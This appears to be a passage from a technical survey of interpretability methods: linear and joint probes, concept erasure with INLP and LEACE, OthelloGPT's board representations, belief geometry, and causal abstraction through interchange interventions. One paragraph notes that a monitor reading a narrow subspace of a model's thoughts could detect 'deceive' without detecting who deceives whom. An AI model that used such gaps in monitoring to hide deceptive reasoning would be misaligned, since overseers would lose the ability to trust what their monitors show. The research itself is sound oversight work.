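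The score, ψ, correlated at 0.83 with the directly measured effect of changing the concept in the synthetic text. However, a high ψ can result from general damage to the classifier as well as from reliance on the concept. If the clean classifier gets 100% on the minority group and another guesses at random and gets 50%, the second has a ψ of 0.5 even though it doesn't use the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier together with a probe and penalises activations that let the probe predict the concept. On MultiNLI this lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero, and it made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on κ. Even perfect removal would leave the probe at that level, because the main task's features predict the concept that well.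 Probe accuracy therefore could not show whether the concept's features had been removed.

### How much image probes rely on the background

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested what probes learn in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The activations had far more dimensions than each probe had training images, so every probe fitted its training data perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that high-dimensional activations make spurious correlations especially likely.

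For each object, they then collected 50 images that the standard probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine of 0.62. For comparison, probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

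Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the second probe was trained on the first one's false positives. If the first probe responded only to the object's own feature, plus noise, its false positives would be images that happened to score high on that feature, and a second probe trained on them would recover much the same direction.

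In their other test, which does not have this problem, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, so the object's usual surroundings were no longer a clue. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the fall may come from the artificial look of the edited images, but probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63% to 59%. These probes are therefore better for finding a direction for the object itself, even though they are less accurate than the standard probes on ordinary images.

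### Balanced and counterfactual data

A probe for one concept may still pick up another when the training data are balanced so that the two labels are uncorrelated. Balance removes any gain in accuracy from using the wrong feature, but the four points above are balanced and the max-margin probe still slants.

Counterfactual data work better in this example. Suppose we add a partner for each margin point, with the same concept value and the opposite value of the other feature. The partners are (−1, 1), labelled +, and (1, −1), labelled −. The other feature then no longer separates the points nearest the clean boundary, and the max-margin probe becomes (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept feature is a single number, the probe uses the other feature only if that feature separates the margin points.

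Real activations don't come with labelled features, so researchers have to edit the inputs instead, by hand or by rule. Adding a negation word to a sentence is easy, but nobody knows how to rewrite a tweet so that only its author's gender changes. The result also depends on whether the edits cover all the ways a concept can appear. Researchers can at least use datasets with a controlled level of correlation between concepts to measure how much a probe for one picks up another.

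### Control tasks and conditional probing

The control tasks described earlier address memorisation, a different problem, and their random labels don't correlate with any other concept. A "sentiment" probe that detects only the topic would still score 90% on the texts where topic and sentiment are correlated. If the control probe scores at chance, subtracting its score leaves the sentiment probe's full advantage over chance.

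Conditional probing controls for the second concept. A researcher trains one probe for sentiment on the topic label alone and another on the topic label and the activation, then compares their accuracy. The first probe reaches 90% in this collection, so the second must exceed 90% to show that the activation contains readable information about sentiment beyond what the topic label provides.

This requires knowing which second concept matters and having labels for it. A gain shows that the activation holds extra information about sentiment, but not that the original sentiment probe used that information or that steering with the probe's weight vector would change only sentiment.

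### Erasure by equalising class means

Some of INLP's damage comes from its reliance on trained probes. *LEACE* (2023) instead removes a concept with a formula. It uses a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because replacing every activation with the mean of its class never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If those means are all equal, the classifier then gives the same output for every input, which is a constant guess.

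Many linear maps make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept it reduces to

r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where c is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance of all the activations and μ is their mean. In the four-point example, the class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the formula turns (a, b) into (a, −a). Both classes then consist of the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no classifier can recover the label, and the other feature is intact.

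Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing on BERT with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which projects out differences between class means without the covariance correction. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before removal. The table gives its accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions:

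| Method | Syntactic dependency | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while the other two methods removed between 12 and 45. For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its results don't show whether BERT used those properties. Mean projection and LEACE caused smaller drops, but the random removals they were compared with caused almost none. Most of the collapse that Elazar and colleagues saw for fine-grained parts of speech therefore probably came from removing other information, though BERT does seem to use part-of-speech information or something that correlates with it.

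Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the network after removal. Accuracy rose to about 97% with mean projection and LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% with INLP. They take this to confirm that the missing property caused the drop. But 97% is higher than the original 94.1%, so the labels probably did more than replace the missing property, which makes the recovery weaker evidence for that conclusion.

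### Erasure when the labels are correlated

LEACE did not change the other feature in the four-point example because that feature had the same average in both classes. When labels are correlated, these averages usually differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEACE must then either lose the linear signal for the second label or leave the erased concept linearly readable among examples that have the same second label.

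Suppose we erase sentiment from the collection of science and fantasy texts but want to keep a topic score that averages 1 for science and 0 for other texts, whatever their sentiment. Since 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative texts are about science, this score would average 0.9 for positive texts and 0.1 for negative ones. But erasing sentiment requires the two averages to be equal. To make them equal while keeping the gap of 1 between topics within each sentiment, positive texts must score 0.8 lower than negative texts on the same topic. Sentiment can then be read from the score within each topic, and positive science texts score only 0.2 above negative texts on other topics.

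He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, in which a collapsed lung often appears with a chest tube, its usual treatment. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Erasing the tube concept with LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small nonlinear network fell by only 0.021.

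Probes could still detect the tube after LEACE. Without access to the diagnosis, the better of a linear and a nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.804. The diagnosis alone would give 0.886, so a standard check would have found no leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes still reached 0.771. Part of this comes from nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove.

He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the means only within each diagnosis. It restored the linear AUROC for collapsed lung to 0.865 and left the tube about as readable within a diagnosis as before (0.767). Fitting it requires data with both labels and enough examples of each combination. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The variant also deliberately keeps the correlation between tube and diagnosis, so it suits a researcher who wants to remove only the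 information about the tube that the activation adds beyond the diagnosis.

### Separating a concept from its correlates

These results raise the question of what a correct erasure would remove. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a correct erasure leaves some information about the concept. A hypothetical language model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and one direction encodes grammatical number while another encodes which verb it is. Removing the number direction is the right erasure, but the number is still fully determined by the verb. Eliminating the verb's 0.88 bits of information about number would require removing the verb direction too.

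Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation before measuring. They split each activation into a part h∥ inside the proposed concept subspace and a part h⊥ outside it, and pair the h∥ from one context with the h⊥ from another, independently chosen one. They then use the model's own next-word probabilities, with no extra probe, to assess four properties:

- Erasure: h⊥ carries no information about the concept.
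- Encapsulation: h∥ carries all the information about the concept.
- Containment: h∥ carries no information about the next word beyond the concept.
- Stability: h⊥ keeps all the other information about the next word.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find subspaces for grammatical number in English, grammatical gender in French and several aspects of restaurant reviews in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the subspaces averaged 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. The shortfalls in erasure and encapsulation could mean that LEACE had followed correlated features or that the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly, but the researchers could not tell which.

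An imperfect subspace was still enough to control grammatical number. Replacing h∥ with its value from a context of the opposite number made the models prefer the opposite verb form almost as reliably as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same intervention failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues could use their criteria only to evaluate subspaces found with LEACE, because searching for the best subspace would require summing over all possible activations.

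## What does a probe that reads concepts together find?

A joint probe learns to read many concepts at once, using weights that the concepts share. The earlier methods all start with one probe or one direction per concept, then compare, correct or remove the results. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a joint probe on a network that plays the board game Othello. The game is suitable because its concepts have an obvious structure. Any square can hold either player's disc, and squares have neighbours.

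### OthelloGPT and its 192 directions

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters and activations of 512 numbers. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The games were written as lists of squares such as "D3", and the model never received the board itself as input.

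Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations with 99% accuracy when the labels are "current player", "opponent" and "empty", but they do much worse when "black" and "white" replace the two player labels. With the first set of labels, a three-way probe for each of the 64 squares gives 192 weight vectors.

Black and white are harder for a linear probe to read because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's turn, and no weighted sum of the two concepts can compute this. Nonlinear probes can compute it, with an error rate of 1.7–4.6% in the deeper layers according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

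*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares linear probes on OthelloGPT's activations with linear probes on a much simpler input, a record of which player placed a disc on each square, ignoring later flips. With black and white labels, the probes scored 74.5% on the activations and 76.8% on the record, so using the activations gave no advantage. With current-player and opponent labels, the scores were 98.6% and 80.8%. The 192 directions therefore contain information about flips that a linear probe could not get from the moves alone. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes with current-player and opponent labels also work on transformers trained on variants of the rules, including some trained on a mixture of games.

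### Tensor product representations

A list of 192 directions doesn't record that three of them concern the same square, or that 64 concern the same kind of disc. A similar problem arises with sentences. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if the activation for a sentence were the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. Each combination, such as cats-as-subject, could have its own vector, but a network would need a huge number of them, and the vector for cats-as-subject would have nothing in common with the one for cats-as-object.

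A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, builds the representation of each combination from two smaller vectors. A role vector r stands for the position and a filler vector f for whatever occupies it. Their product rfᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢ × fⱼ. Adding the tables for all positions gives a single table, the binding matrix:

B = r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + …

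Take just two squares, D3 with role vector (1, 0) and D4 with role vector (0, 1). Let the filler vectors be (1, 1) for the current player, (1, −1) for the opponent and (−2, 0) for empty. If the current player holds D3 and the opponent holds D4, then

B = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Swapping the two discs swaps the rows of B, whereas the sum of the four vectors would stay the same. To read D3, we compute r·Bf for each filler f, where r is the role vector for D3. This role vector selects the first row of B, (1, 1), whose dot products with the filler vectors are 2 for the current player, 0 for the opponent and −2 for empty. The highest score correctly identifies the disc on D3 as the current player's.

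Reading with the role vectors themselves is exact here because they are perpendicular and have length 1. If the role vectors are only linearly independent, exact recovery requires a separate reading vector for each position, whose inner product is 1 with that position's role vector and 0 with the others. With more positions than dimensions, no such set of reading vectors exists, so the reading of one position includes some interference from others.

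### From an activation to a board

In OthelloGPT nobody knows B in advance, so the joint probe has to compute it from the activation h. It learns a role vector r_s for each of the 64 squares, a filler vector f_c for each of the three labels, and a linear map M:

B = M(h), score(s, c) = r_s·Bf_c.

A softmax turns each square's three scores into probabilities, and training adjusts M and all the vectors together to match the true boards. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg mostly analyse a version with 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional filler vectors, so B is a 52 × 2 table of numbers. High accuracy required at least two filler dimensions. One of the two main axes among the learned fillers separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

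Although the score is a product of three terms, only B depends on the activation. The score is therefore still a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights

w̃_{s,c} = Mᵀ vec(r_s f_cᵀ),

where vec writes a table out as one long vector and M is in matrix form. Any such joint probe contains 192 linear directions, and it cannot read anything that separate linear probes could not. It differs in requiring those directions to share parts.

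Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compared the joint probe's directions with those of independently trained probes. The two sets matched almost perfectly when the square vectors had 64 dimensions, but a probe of that size can give every square its own dimension, so it is equivalent to the separate probes. With 56 dimensions, the squares had to share dimensions, and the match was still close.

### How much the sharing explains

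The joint probe was as accurate as the separate ones with far fewer parameters. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg applied a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) to the separate probes' weights to check whether they could be compressed just as well without assuming anything about squares and discs. The SVD replaces each of the 192 weight vectors with a combination of k shared vectors, chosen to minimise the squared error in the weights.

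| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probes, three vectors per square | 98,304 | 99% |
| Separate probes, rewritten with two vectors per square | 65,536 | 99% |
| Joint probe, 52 dimensions per square | 56,582 | 99% |
| Truncated SVD, k = 80 | 56,320 | 85% |
| Truncated SVD, k = 120 | 84,480 | 99% |

The second row follows from the softmax and is not in their comparison. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can subtract the "empty" vector from the other two and then drop it. Most of the joint probe's saving comes from removing this redundancy, and sharing among squares saves only about 14% more.

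The SVD comparison shows that the assumed structure is efficient. The joint probe's directions span up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, and it needs only 3,334 numbers to specify how to combine them. An SVD needs 192 numbers per dimension to do the same, so an SVD of the same total size can have only 80 dimensions. The SVD is a somewhat weak baseline, though, because a compressed probe trained directly on the boards might lose less accuracy.

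We can infer little about OthelloGPT from high accuracy alone, because a joint probe also reached 99% when trained on control encodings designed to have no shared structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg made these encodings by giving each of the 192 combinations of square and label its own random vector, then representing each board as the sum of its 64 vectors.

The better evidence for shared structure is in the learned square vectors. For each square, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found as many nearest vectors as the square has neighbours on the board (three in a corner, eight in the middle). About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, and most of the rest to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. They then tested how well the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the cosine between their vectors, over all 2,016 pairs:

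| Training data for the joint probe | Variance in cosines explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random vectors, real boards | 0.24 |
| Boards with randomly drawn labels | 0.03 |

The contents of neighbouring squares on real boards are correlated, which probably explains why the random vectors score 0.24 instead of nearly zero. The further rise to 0.54 must come from OthelloGPT's activations.

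It is less clear what in the activations causes it. The fit does not determine the angles between the square vectors, because B can compensate for any invertible change of coordinates in them, as with the word vectors that Park and colleagues studied. The training procedure therefore influences which angles appear. In a full-size version with separate vectors for rows and columns, the row vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another and did not reflect which rows are adjacent. The random-vector control had the same kind of training, so the procedure alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.24 and 0.54. But that control also lacks the other information in OthelloGPT's activations, such as which moves are legal, and this information can act as correlated noise that changes the directions of the probe weights.

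Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also used both kinds of probe for steering. They chose an occupied square and changed its label to the other player or to empty, keeping only changes that left a legal board with a different set of legal moves. For the joint probe, this means changing the binding matrix by

ΔB = r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and converting ΔB into a change in the activation with the pseudo-inverse of M. They then counted the moves that OthelloGPT wrongly predicted or wrongly left out. Both methods brought the errors close to zero on 1,000 test boards, even when several squares changed together. They tried many steering strengths on each board, which probably flatters both methods, and the result gives no reason to prefer the joint probe.

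The joint probe does make it easy to work out side effects. The same ΔB changes the score for label c on another square t in proportion to

(r_t·r_s)((f_new − f_old)·f_c).

Squares with similar vectors, which are often neighbours, should therefore shift most. The low error counts suggest that these shifts were usually too small to affect the predicted moves.

A joint probe like this also requires the researcher to know the structure in advance, in this case that squares are the roles and discs are the fillers. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored in this way, not that the model itself computes with tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and discs.

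### Who did what to whom

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applies the same idea to sentences, but fits the model in the opposite direction, from the known words and their grammatical positions to the network's activation. It learns word vectors, position vectors and a linear map that together reproduce that activation. The sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The fitted formula explained over 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and over 60% in three language models.

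The researchers calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from this one formula, without training them separately. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The subject probe and the object probe use the same vector for "chef" and differ only in the position they read. Two separately trained probes would not reveal this connection.

The formula can also describe information that linear probes read poorly. In some small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse a list of numbers, linear probes could not fully recover the number at certain positions. Yet when the researchers replaced each network's activation with the formula's approximation, the networks they tested still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average.

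McCoy and colleagues fitted their approximation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which it was. A list of unrelated vectors, one for each pair of word and position, would have no entry for "scientist" as the subject, so this result is evidence that the formula is more than such a list. They also edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if the doctor had helped the clever lawyer, which is evidence that it uses these bindings.

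The part of the activation a researcher reads can matter as much as the type of probe. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters represent who acts and who is acted on. They varied word order and grammatical construction so that the role could not be inferred from position alone. Linear probes on the full activation recovered the role almost perfectly, including for pairs of people not in the training data.

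They then restricted the probes to a small subspace that other researchers had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts. This subspace consists of directions that each make one particular word more likely. The probes did worse there than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that read only this subspace might detect the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" but not who plans to deceive whom.

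### When a belief splits into separate parts

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so someone who knows the moves can be certain about each square. Most texts leave some concepts uncertain, as the ambiguous opening sentence described earlier does. The probability of a combination of concepts may then differ from the product of their separate probabilities. Shai and colleagues derive a condition under which the separate probabilities are enough.

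Suppose that two hidden variables have values s₁ and s₂, and that the current belief is a product, p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂). A token x then arrives and the variables move to new values s₁′ and s₂′. The condition is that the probability of this step also splits into two factors:

P(x, s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂) = g₁(x, s₁, s₁′) · g₂(x, s₂, s₂′).

To update the belief, we multiply it by this probability and sum over the old values. The double sum separates into

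[Σ p₁(s₁) g₁(x, s₁, s₁′)] · [Σ p₂(s₂) g₂(x, s₂, s₂′)],

which, once rescaled to sum to 1, is again a product. A network can therefore update each belief on its own and never lose information.

Separate beliefs about concepts can be exactly right for every input even when the concepts influence one another in the data. One process may follow different rules depending on what another has just produced, as long as the token reveals that output. Shai and colleagues tested this with a chain of five processes in which each depended on the ones before it. Five separate beliefs require ten dimensions, and ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations.

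Random tokens break the condition, as a small example shows. Take two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and four tokens, one for each combination. Half the time the network receives the correct token, and otherwise it receives one of the four at random. After the token for "1, 1", the correct beliefs are:

| Hidden bits | Joint belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | .625 | .5625 |
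| 1, 0 | .125 | .1875 |
| 0, 1 | .125 | .1875 |
| 0, 0 | .125 | .0625 |

Each bit on its own has a .75 probability of being 1. If the second bit turns out to be 0, the token must have been random, so the probability that the first bit is 1 should return to .5. Someone who kept only a separate belief about each bit would leave it at .75.

In the random-token experiments described earlier, replacing up to 5% of tokens had little effect on the number of dimensions the trained transformers used, but replacing 10% or more increased it. Even when half the tokens were random, the spread of activations across dimensions looked more like that of separate beliefs than of a full joint belief.

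Separate probes could not have settled which kind of belief the networks held. Shai and colleagues did recover all five beliefs with linear regression, but this would also work on a network that stored the full joint belief, because

p₁(s₁) = Σ p(s₁, s₂), summed over s₂,

is a linear function of the joint belief. Counting dimensions does distinguish the two cases when the processes are independent: a joint belief would have needed 135 dimensions for 95% of the variation, and the network used 11. The main network's activations had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 also kept the beliefs separate.

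Conversely, a linear probe for two concepts together could do badly even though the network has all the information needed to compute the combination. If the network stores only the separate probabilities p and q, the probability of both concepts together is pq, and no weighted sum of p and q equals pq for all values.

To find out where each belief was stored, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, and the subspaces together spanned 12, so they shared few directions. A direct measurement of overlap showed that the two main dimensions for each process had become nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The dimension count alone could not establish this, since two lines at a small angle also span two dimensions. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less sharply. One with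 32 numbers per activation used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 used about 16.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures arise for variables such as syntactic role. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) warns against confusing the arrangement of a concept's values, such as the days of the week on a circle, with the arrangement of beliefs, in which each point is a probability distribution over those values.

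### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The researchers knew the distribution's mean μ and standard deviation σ, but the model was not told them. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so its activations had to reflect both μ and σ.

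When μ rose from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, the average activation moved along a smooth curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a nine-class probe to read μ in steps of 50. It was 87% accurate in the earliest layer and 99% in the last. The probe's weight vectors for nearby means pointed in similar directions, and they could approximate the vector for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the curve they tested it, so no single direction represented "larger mean" throughout. Because σ was 100 in every example, the accuracy figures do not show whether the same probe could read μ at a different spread.

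The curvature affected steering. Sarfati and colleagues tried to change the model's belief from a mean of 300 to one of 500 by moving the activation halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700. The mean of the predicted numbers rose as intended, but their spread became much too large, an error that measuring only the mean would have missed. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

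Mean and spread also changed together without steering in another experiment, where the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first thousand numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adapted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. During that time, the model would have appeared settled on the new distribution to anyone using only a probe for the mean.

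Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the activations had separate parts for the two variables. If they did, the average activation c(μ, σ) would satisfy

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + u(μ) + v(σ),

with u depending only on the mean and v only on the spread. They estimated u from prompts with σ = 100 and v from prompts with μ = 500, and predicted the activations for other combinations. The predictions clearly missed the true averages.

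The task itself is one reason the prediction failed. The logarithm of a normal distribution's density at x contains the term xμ/σ², which multiplies the mean μ by a function of the spread σ. Apart from a normalisation step, the model computes its scores for the next number as weighted sums of its final activation. Weighted sums of u(μ) + v(σ) can't produce this term, so the activation or the normalisation must combine μ and σ. The failed prediction therefore doesn't show that the model's beliefs about μ and σ are correlated, because predicting the next number requires combining them even when both are known exactly.

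## How are causal relations among concepts tested?

A joint probe can show how a network arranges several concepts in its activations, but not whether the network computes one concept from another. For example, a language model asked which continent a city is in might find the country first and derive the continent from it, or it might recall the continent directly and use the country only for other questions. Probes could read both concepts equally well in either case. To find out, a researcher has to change the network's representation of the country and see whether the continent changes too.

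Causal abstraction is a framework for testing causal relations among concepts. The researcher writes a small causal model of what the network might be computing, then checks whether interventions on the network have the effects the causal model predicts.

### Two routes to the same result

The small model, called the high-level causal model H, consists of named variables and a rule for computing each one. The network is also a causal model, L, whose variables are the numbers in its activations. An alignment map τ assigns each variable in H its own part of the activations and converts the contents of that part into a value of the variable. The map omits any part of the network that has no counterpart in H.

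H is an abstraction of L under τ if

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into high-level terms. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then intervene on H. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a condition of this kind as two routes that end in the same place. They also introduced constructive abstraction, the version in which every high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables.

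H can have far fewer arrows than the network has connections. In a fully connected network, each number depends on every number in the previous layer, but H needs an arrow only where that dependence affects the variables H describes.

### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The network might compute S = a + b and then S + c, or it might compute T = b + c and then a + T. Both give the right total for every input, so the network's ordinary outputs can't distinguish them.

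An interchange intervention can. The researcher runs the network on a source input and copies part of its activation into the network's run on a base input. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), with total 6, and the source is (4, 5, 1), with total 10. If the copied part carries S, the source's value of 9 replaces the base's value of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it carries T, the source's value of 6 replaces 5, and the output should be 1 + 6 = 7. Other outputs would point to other contents:

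| Output after the swap | What the copied part could carry |
|---|---|
| 12 | a + b |
| 7 | b + c, or a + c |
| 10 | The whole total |
| 9 | a alone, or b alone |
| 4 | c alone |
| 6 | Nothing that later layers use |

A single pair of inputs is not enough, because different contents can give the same output. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), both hypotheses would have predicted 12. In general, the predicted output is a′ + b′ + c if S is swapped and a + b′ + c′ if T is swapped, where the primes mark the source's digits. The two predictions are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c.

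Now suppose that a layer computes the three numbers (a + b, c, b + c) and the next layer adds the first two. Linear probes can read both S and T perfectly. But copying the first number from the source changes the output to 12, while copying the third leaves it at 6, so the network uses S but not T to compute the output. Geiger and colleagues construct a similar network, in which one number always equals the sum of the first two inputs but has no effect on the output.

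Swaps don't always favor one hypothesis. If a layer held a, b and c separately and the next layer added all three, copying a and b together would give 12, and copying b and c together would give 7. Both hypotheses would pass, each with its own alignment. A further test is to copy only a piece of the part that stands for S. If this gives 9, the part holds a and b separately and not just their sum.

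*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) compared two such hypotheses for a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could have computed either the two squares or the sum and the difference. Probes decoded the squares about as well as possible and the sum and difference hardly at all, and interchange interventions also supported the squares. In a second task, a nonlinear probe reliably decoded a variable that the task did not require, while linear probes and interventions identified only the required ones. Probes can therefore be enough to choose between hypotheses when they can decode only one hypothesis's variables, but a flexible probe may make both look plausible.

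### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which they agree. For N pairs of a base b and a source s, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[L_X←s(b) = H_X←s(b)].

Here X←s means giving the variable X its value from the source, and 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means that the network and H gave the same output for every swap tested.

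The same IIA can be strong evidence in one task and weak evidence in another. If the addition network's inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, swapping a part that the network ignores gives the output predicted by the hypothesis for S only when the base and the source have the same a + b. Such a part has an IIA of 6.7%, as does a part that carries T. In a task with two equally common answers, an ignored part could score about 50%, because about half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can exclude these matches by counting only swaps that should change the output.

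Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA is computed by comparing only outputs, without examining H's graph. Evidence for a particular arrow in the graph therefore has to come from the choice of interventions.

### Testing an edge between two concepts

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define A as a direct cause of B if changing A changes B under some fixed setting of all the other variables. Suppose A is the country, B is the continent, and a researcher has found a part of the activations for each, with the continent's part in a later layer.

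To test whether concept A affects concept B, a researcher first changes A in the network's activations and then reads B. For example, the researcher runs the network on a question about Lyon, replaces the part of the activations that represents the country with the same part from a question about Osaka, and reads the continent at a later layer. The continent should be Asia if the network derives it from the country, and Europe if it doesn't. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes software that can do this, for example by intervening at layer 8 and collecting activations at layer 10 for a probe.

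As with steering, the copied vector may raise the continent probe's score directly, without any computation by the network. One safeguard is to apply the probe immediately after the swap, before any later layer runs, because a change in the score at that point comes from the copied vector itself.

Another safeguard is to copy the resulting activation into a third run and check the network's answer. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-2. They copied an early activation for "language" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", so that the prompt would act like a question about Italy's language. They then copied a later activation from this altered run into a run on "The capital of Spain is", and "Italian" appeared among the five most likely next words. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a researcher can follow an effect from an earlier activation to a later one and then to the output.

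Next, the researcher holds B fixed while changing A, by copying Osaka's country part again but resetting the continent part to its value for Lyon. If the network still answers "Europe", the country affects this answer only through the continent part. If it answers "Asia", the country also affects the answer by another route, perhaps through a second copy of the continent that the alignment missed. Similarly, to test whether the edge from country to continent is direct or runs through a third concept, such as the language spoken, the researcher holds that concept fixed while changing the country and reading the continent.

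Finally, the researcher changes A and B together, using a different source for each. This requires a question whose answer depends on both, such as "Is this city in a French-speaking country in Africa?" Suppose the base is Osaka, the country comes from Lyon, and the continent comes from Nairobi. The high-level model predicts "yes", although the correct answer for each of the three cities is "no".

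Copying only one of the two parts into the run on Osaka should leave the answer at "no", so both of these one-variable swaps would give the expected answer even if the network ignored the copied part. Other bases would catch some such failures. For example, copying Nairobi's continent into the run on Lyon should give "yes". But the network could then get the country from anywhere in its run on Lyon, not only from the part the researcher found. Only the double swap tests whether the two parts the researcher found are together enough to produce the answer. It can also reveal that the parts overlap, in which case copying one overwrites some of the other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses swaps with a separate source for each variable to test whether differences in numbers and in units both affect a model's comparisons.

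Swaps also provide little evidence of how a variable gets its value. A part of the network can act exactly like a + b even if the network computes it differently from H. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, therefore define a stricter, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each rule in H must also match a specific set of the network's components. They leave open how often ordinary examples of causal abstraction would meet this standard.

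### An early comparison of probes and swaps

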